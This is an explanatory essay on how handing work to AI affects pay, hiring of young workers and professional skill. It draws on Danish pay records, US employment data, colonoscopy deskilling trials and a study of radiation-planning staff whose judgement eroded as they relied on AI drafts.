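In the model, pay rises as automation advances, then drops suddenly when automation reaches the job's most expert task. Ruth can't predict the drop from her pay, because every earlier handover has made her better off and given her good reason to expect the same from the next one. Each advance in automation increases total output in the model but makes somebody worse off.

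Autor and Thompson's data can't directly test this predicted rise and sudden fall, because their task lists come from only two dates and show which tasks went but not in what order. Their closest real example follows the opposite pattern. Amazon's inventory systems first took the thinking out of warehouse work, and an undercover worker said in 2013 that "we are machines, we are robots". Amazon now aims to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades, and the remaining jobs may become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

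Handing over drudgery first doesn't guarantee handing over the easy work first, because a dull task can still require expertise. Autor and Thompson found that in basic clerical and record-keeping jobs, the routine tasks were often the ones that required the most expertise. Payroll clerks in the WORKBank survey were keen to have AI correct earlier pay errors. This work is no doubt tedious, but it takes knowledge of tax and pay rules that most people lack. If every employer handed it to AI, payroll clerks might end up in the same position as the inventory clerks.

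Workers in the same occupation can fare differently too. Freund and Mann use a model to predict that in jobs such as office administration, AI will lower the pay of workers who specialise in processing information and raise the pay of those who are good with customers or at coordinating colleagues. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) point out that AI can also speed up or simplify a task that a person still does. A simpler task could let newcomers into a job even if nobody has handed a task to AI.

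### Danish pay records

Generative AI had not changed pay in Denmark by the end of 2024, even among people who used it daily. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can help with, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people and got answers from 25,000, at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark then linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

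The researchers compared how pay had changed since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 among chatbot users and similar non-users. Comparing changes rather than levels matters because the users already earned more before the launch. The difference was close to zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. There was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who reported large time savings. According to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary by RFBerlin, the institute that published the paper, 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

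Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks, which fits the denser days at the Berkeley company. About 17% of users whose employers supported AI also had tasks that did not exist before, compared with 8% of those whose employers did nothing to support it. RFBerlin reports that 35% of these new tasks involved reviewing AI output or ensuring compliance, such as teachers checking for AI-written homework. Some of the saved time therefore went into checking, and any remaining gain did not reach people's pay. Employers may have kept it, or it may have been smaller than users thought, as METR found with software developers.

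People who used chatbots were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. This is a hopeful sign that AI may help people into better jobs, but people often change jobs because they are offered more money, so it would be wrong to credit AI with the whole 12 points.

The records end in December 2024, before AI agents were common at work. The study compares users with non-users, and daily users with occasional ones, but does not separate people who handed over the easy part of their job from people who handed over the expert part. It therefore measures how using a chatbot affects pay, but provides little evidence about what happens as a handover grows.

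### Young workers in the United States

The evidence on jobs is more worrying for people starting out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) use records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. They sort occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with, and track employment by age. Their August 2026 revision includes data up to June 2026.

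Researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% is a gap between young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations, not a 19% fall in employment. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), the researchers' own summary, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%, and nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

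Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. Young people also lost ground in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge learned through practice. This pattern would be expected if AI were taking over the tasks that new graduates can already do.

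It is much less certain that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose sharply at about the same time, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that interest rates affect employment as a whole but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than the rest. The gap has kept widening since rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms or account for remote work.

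Other checks weaken the case, and the researchers report them candidly:

- The gap shrinks when they account for education.
- Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use.
- The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.
- Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring vary more with how the researchers set them up.

They call their results descriptive patterns and say that no single study, including theirs, settles the matter.

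Other recent studies have mixed findings. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) summarises two that used US data. Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew through 2024 in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's launch, but some of that trend may have started earlier. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, because few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. ProMarket reports a study by Lodefalk, Löthman, Koch and Engberg that found little effect on total employment, but slower hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations where young women are concentrated. A review by the think tank Brookings, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, judges the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

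The Danish study bears on the dispute because it records which employers took up AI, whereas exposure measures only what AI could do in an occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career jobs in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbots did not drive it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, like Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, found junior employment declining in the United States. An earlier version of Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's study identified firms that had adopted AI by their job adverts asking for generative AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such adverts show who uses an ordinary chatbot.

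Both the Danish and the American results could be right. The Danish records end 18 months earlier, and the American gap has grown since. A firm might also leave junior posts empty because it expects AI to do the work soon, in which case hiring would fall before adoption rose. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening on a large scale.

The American figures don't fit Autor and Thompson's prediction well either. In their example of software engineering, AI takes over routine code and debugging, which are side tasks for a senior engineer but the core skill of a junior one. Senior pay should therefore rise and junior pay should fall, while junior employment may grow as people with less technical training come in. In the payroll data, young workers' employment fell but their base pay did not. Pay may just be slow to adjust. Senior staff may also be using AI to do the junior work themselves,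 so that the junior job disappears instead of becoming easier to enter.

### Skill when the AI is switched off

Pay and hiring records cannot show whether people are getting worse at their work. Researchers have tested this most directly among doctors who perform colonoscopies, which use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

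*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points that could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. Another review, *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, gives the later rate as 22.1%, but 145 out of 648 is 22.4%.

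Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on AI. This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise the comparison between the two periods, so the patients or the season may have differed. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the finding as an early signal, and reports finding no other direct evidence in its search that doctors lose skill this way.

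Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have stopped looking as hard because they had got used to a system that would point things out. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on. If the problem is attention, it may go away when doctors stop using the AI.

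Their own trial tested roughly this. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
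| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped, so any loss may be temporary.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. The group was also, on average, about 17 months further into its training than in the first phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without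 AI held up. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study "a reassuring signal".

These studies compare periods that begin or end on the date someone switched the AI on or off. They measure what happens to people who work beside AI for a few months, not to people who gradually hand over more work to it.

### Harm that does not show at first

A study of cancer specialists comes closer to gradual delegation, though it rests mostly on what people said. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first 12 months of routine use of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans at a North American hospital group. Each plan must deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the organs around it. The 42 participants included radiation oncologists, the physicists who look after the machines, and dosimetrists,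 who design the plans. The researchers interviewed them, ran five workshops and held 52 sessions in which people thought aloud while they worked.

By the hospital's own measures, the system made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. "Maybe I'm skipping some of my usual tinkering," she said. A senior oncologist said "My intuition is rusting", explaining that he used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan and now did so less often.

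The researchers call these effects asymptomatic because they could not point to any error that anyone had made. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI during a workshop, they managed it but took longer than they used to.

That exercise was informal, and the researchers do not report how fast the same people were before the system arrived. They also expected AI to have this effect, and held workshops where they asked people to reflect on their changing relationship with it, which may have prompted worries people would not otherwise have had. During the year they added a feature that showed staff what colleagues had decided and why, partly to discourage over-reliance on the AI. The study is good evidence that some experienced people felt their judgement slipping, but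 weaker evidence of how far it slipped.

It is nonetheless the best account here of delegation drift in progress. The hospital introduced a system to draft plans, and because the drafts were usually decent, the habit of comparing several plans by hand faded, though nobody had decided that dosimetrists should consider fewer alternatives. Not all the staff became careless. Many judged it sensible to move fast on routine cases, and one senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure even with complex cases, probably because they had not yet made enough plans by hand to know what could go wrong.

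The hospital depends on staff to catch the AI's mistakes and to carry on if it fails. One dosimetrist doubted that they could manage if the system went down for a week. An administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?", but the ordinary figures on speed and plan quality would not show whether staff could cope until the system failed.

### How juniors learn to judge

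The specialists could at least compare themselves with what they had once been able to do, but someone who starts after the handover cannot. Dull work has often also served as training. A junior engineer who fixes small bugs learns how software breaks, and a clerk who reads hundreds of invoices learns what an overcharge looks like. A junior doctor whose ambient scribe drafts every note may get less practice at deciding which parts of a patient's story matter.

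Routine work also used to help pay for that training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a junior costs a firm 30 a year in pay and 5 in a senior colleague's time, and does routine work worth 28. Training her then costs the firm 7 a year. If AI can do the same work for 3, her work saves the firm only 3, and training her costs 32 a year. The firm would need years to recover that, and a competitor could hire her as soon as she became useful.

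Each firm therefore has a reason to stop hiring juniors and recruit experienced people from elsewhere. Autor and Thompson point out that firms cannot all do this indefinitely, because somebody has to give people their first experience. Hiring of young Americans has fallen, as one would expect if firms had begun to reason this way, but that does not prove they have. Nobody has yet followed juniors who started with AI for long enough to see whether they have worse judgement as seniors.

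Autor and Thompson expect that if AI removes some of the steps by which people learn their jobs across many occupations, new arrangements will replace them. Medical residencies, apprenticeships, legal clerkships and flight simulators already give beginners supervised practice outside an ordinary job. These are good precedents, but someone has to pay for them. A profession also takes years to notice that it is short of experienced people, and more years to train them.

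AI may also help people learn. Autor and Thompson cite research on customer service in which AI tools helped junior agents reach mastery sooner. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who first trained with AI later scored better on colonoscopy quality measures than those who trained conventionally. But the study looked back at only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have accounted for much of the difference. How much trainees still do themselves probably matters too. When AI highlights a spot on a screen, the doctor still has to look at it and decide, but when it produces a finished plan or report, a beginner can be left with nothing to do but approve it.

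### Which skills to keep

Workers don't miss every skill they lose. Accounting clerks do less arithmetic by hand than they did in 1980 and are paid 39% more. People have also kept developing new kinds of expertise. About 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940, and MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that new work pays a premium because the expertise it needs is scarce. Autor and Thompson use the phrase "lump of expertise fallacy" for the belief that there is only so much to be expert in. They add that the people who gain the new expertise are usually not the ones who lost the old.

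A skill is probably safe to lose if the machine is always available and nobody needs the skill to check its work. Arithmetic meets both conditions, because calculators are everywhere and almost never wrong. Designing a radiation plan fails the second condition as long as a person has to judge whether the AI's plan is safe. Much of the new work that AI creates is reviewing its output, and people have so far learned to review work by doing it themselves.

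This could change as AI improves. In chess, there was a brief period when a person and a computer together beat either alone, and then the computer became better without the person. If the same happens with radiation plans, dosimetrists' intuition will no longer be needed. Showing that would require tests that compare the AI alone with the AI plus a skilled checker. If the checkers have already lost their skill, the AI alone will look better in such a test even if a skilled checker would have improved the results.

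Until then, the hospital has a fairly easy way to keep the skill. One of its staff made at least one plan a week without the AI, and called it "sharpening the blade". A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before running the AI, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet makes people form a judgement before they see the answer, which ordinary approval does not. These were individual habits, and the researchers did not test whether they worked, though it would be simple to time and grade one unaided plan per person every few months.

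When a physicist argued for time to practise planning by hand, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." But a dosimetrist who does one of 20 weekly plans by hand would still be about 14% faster.
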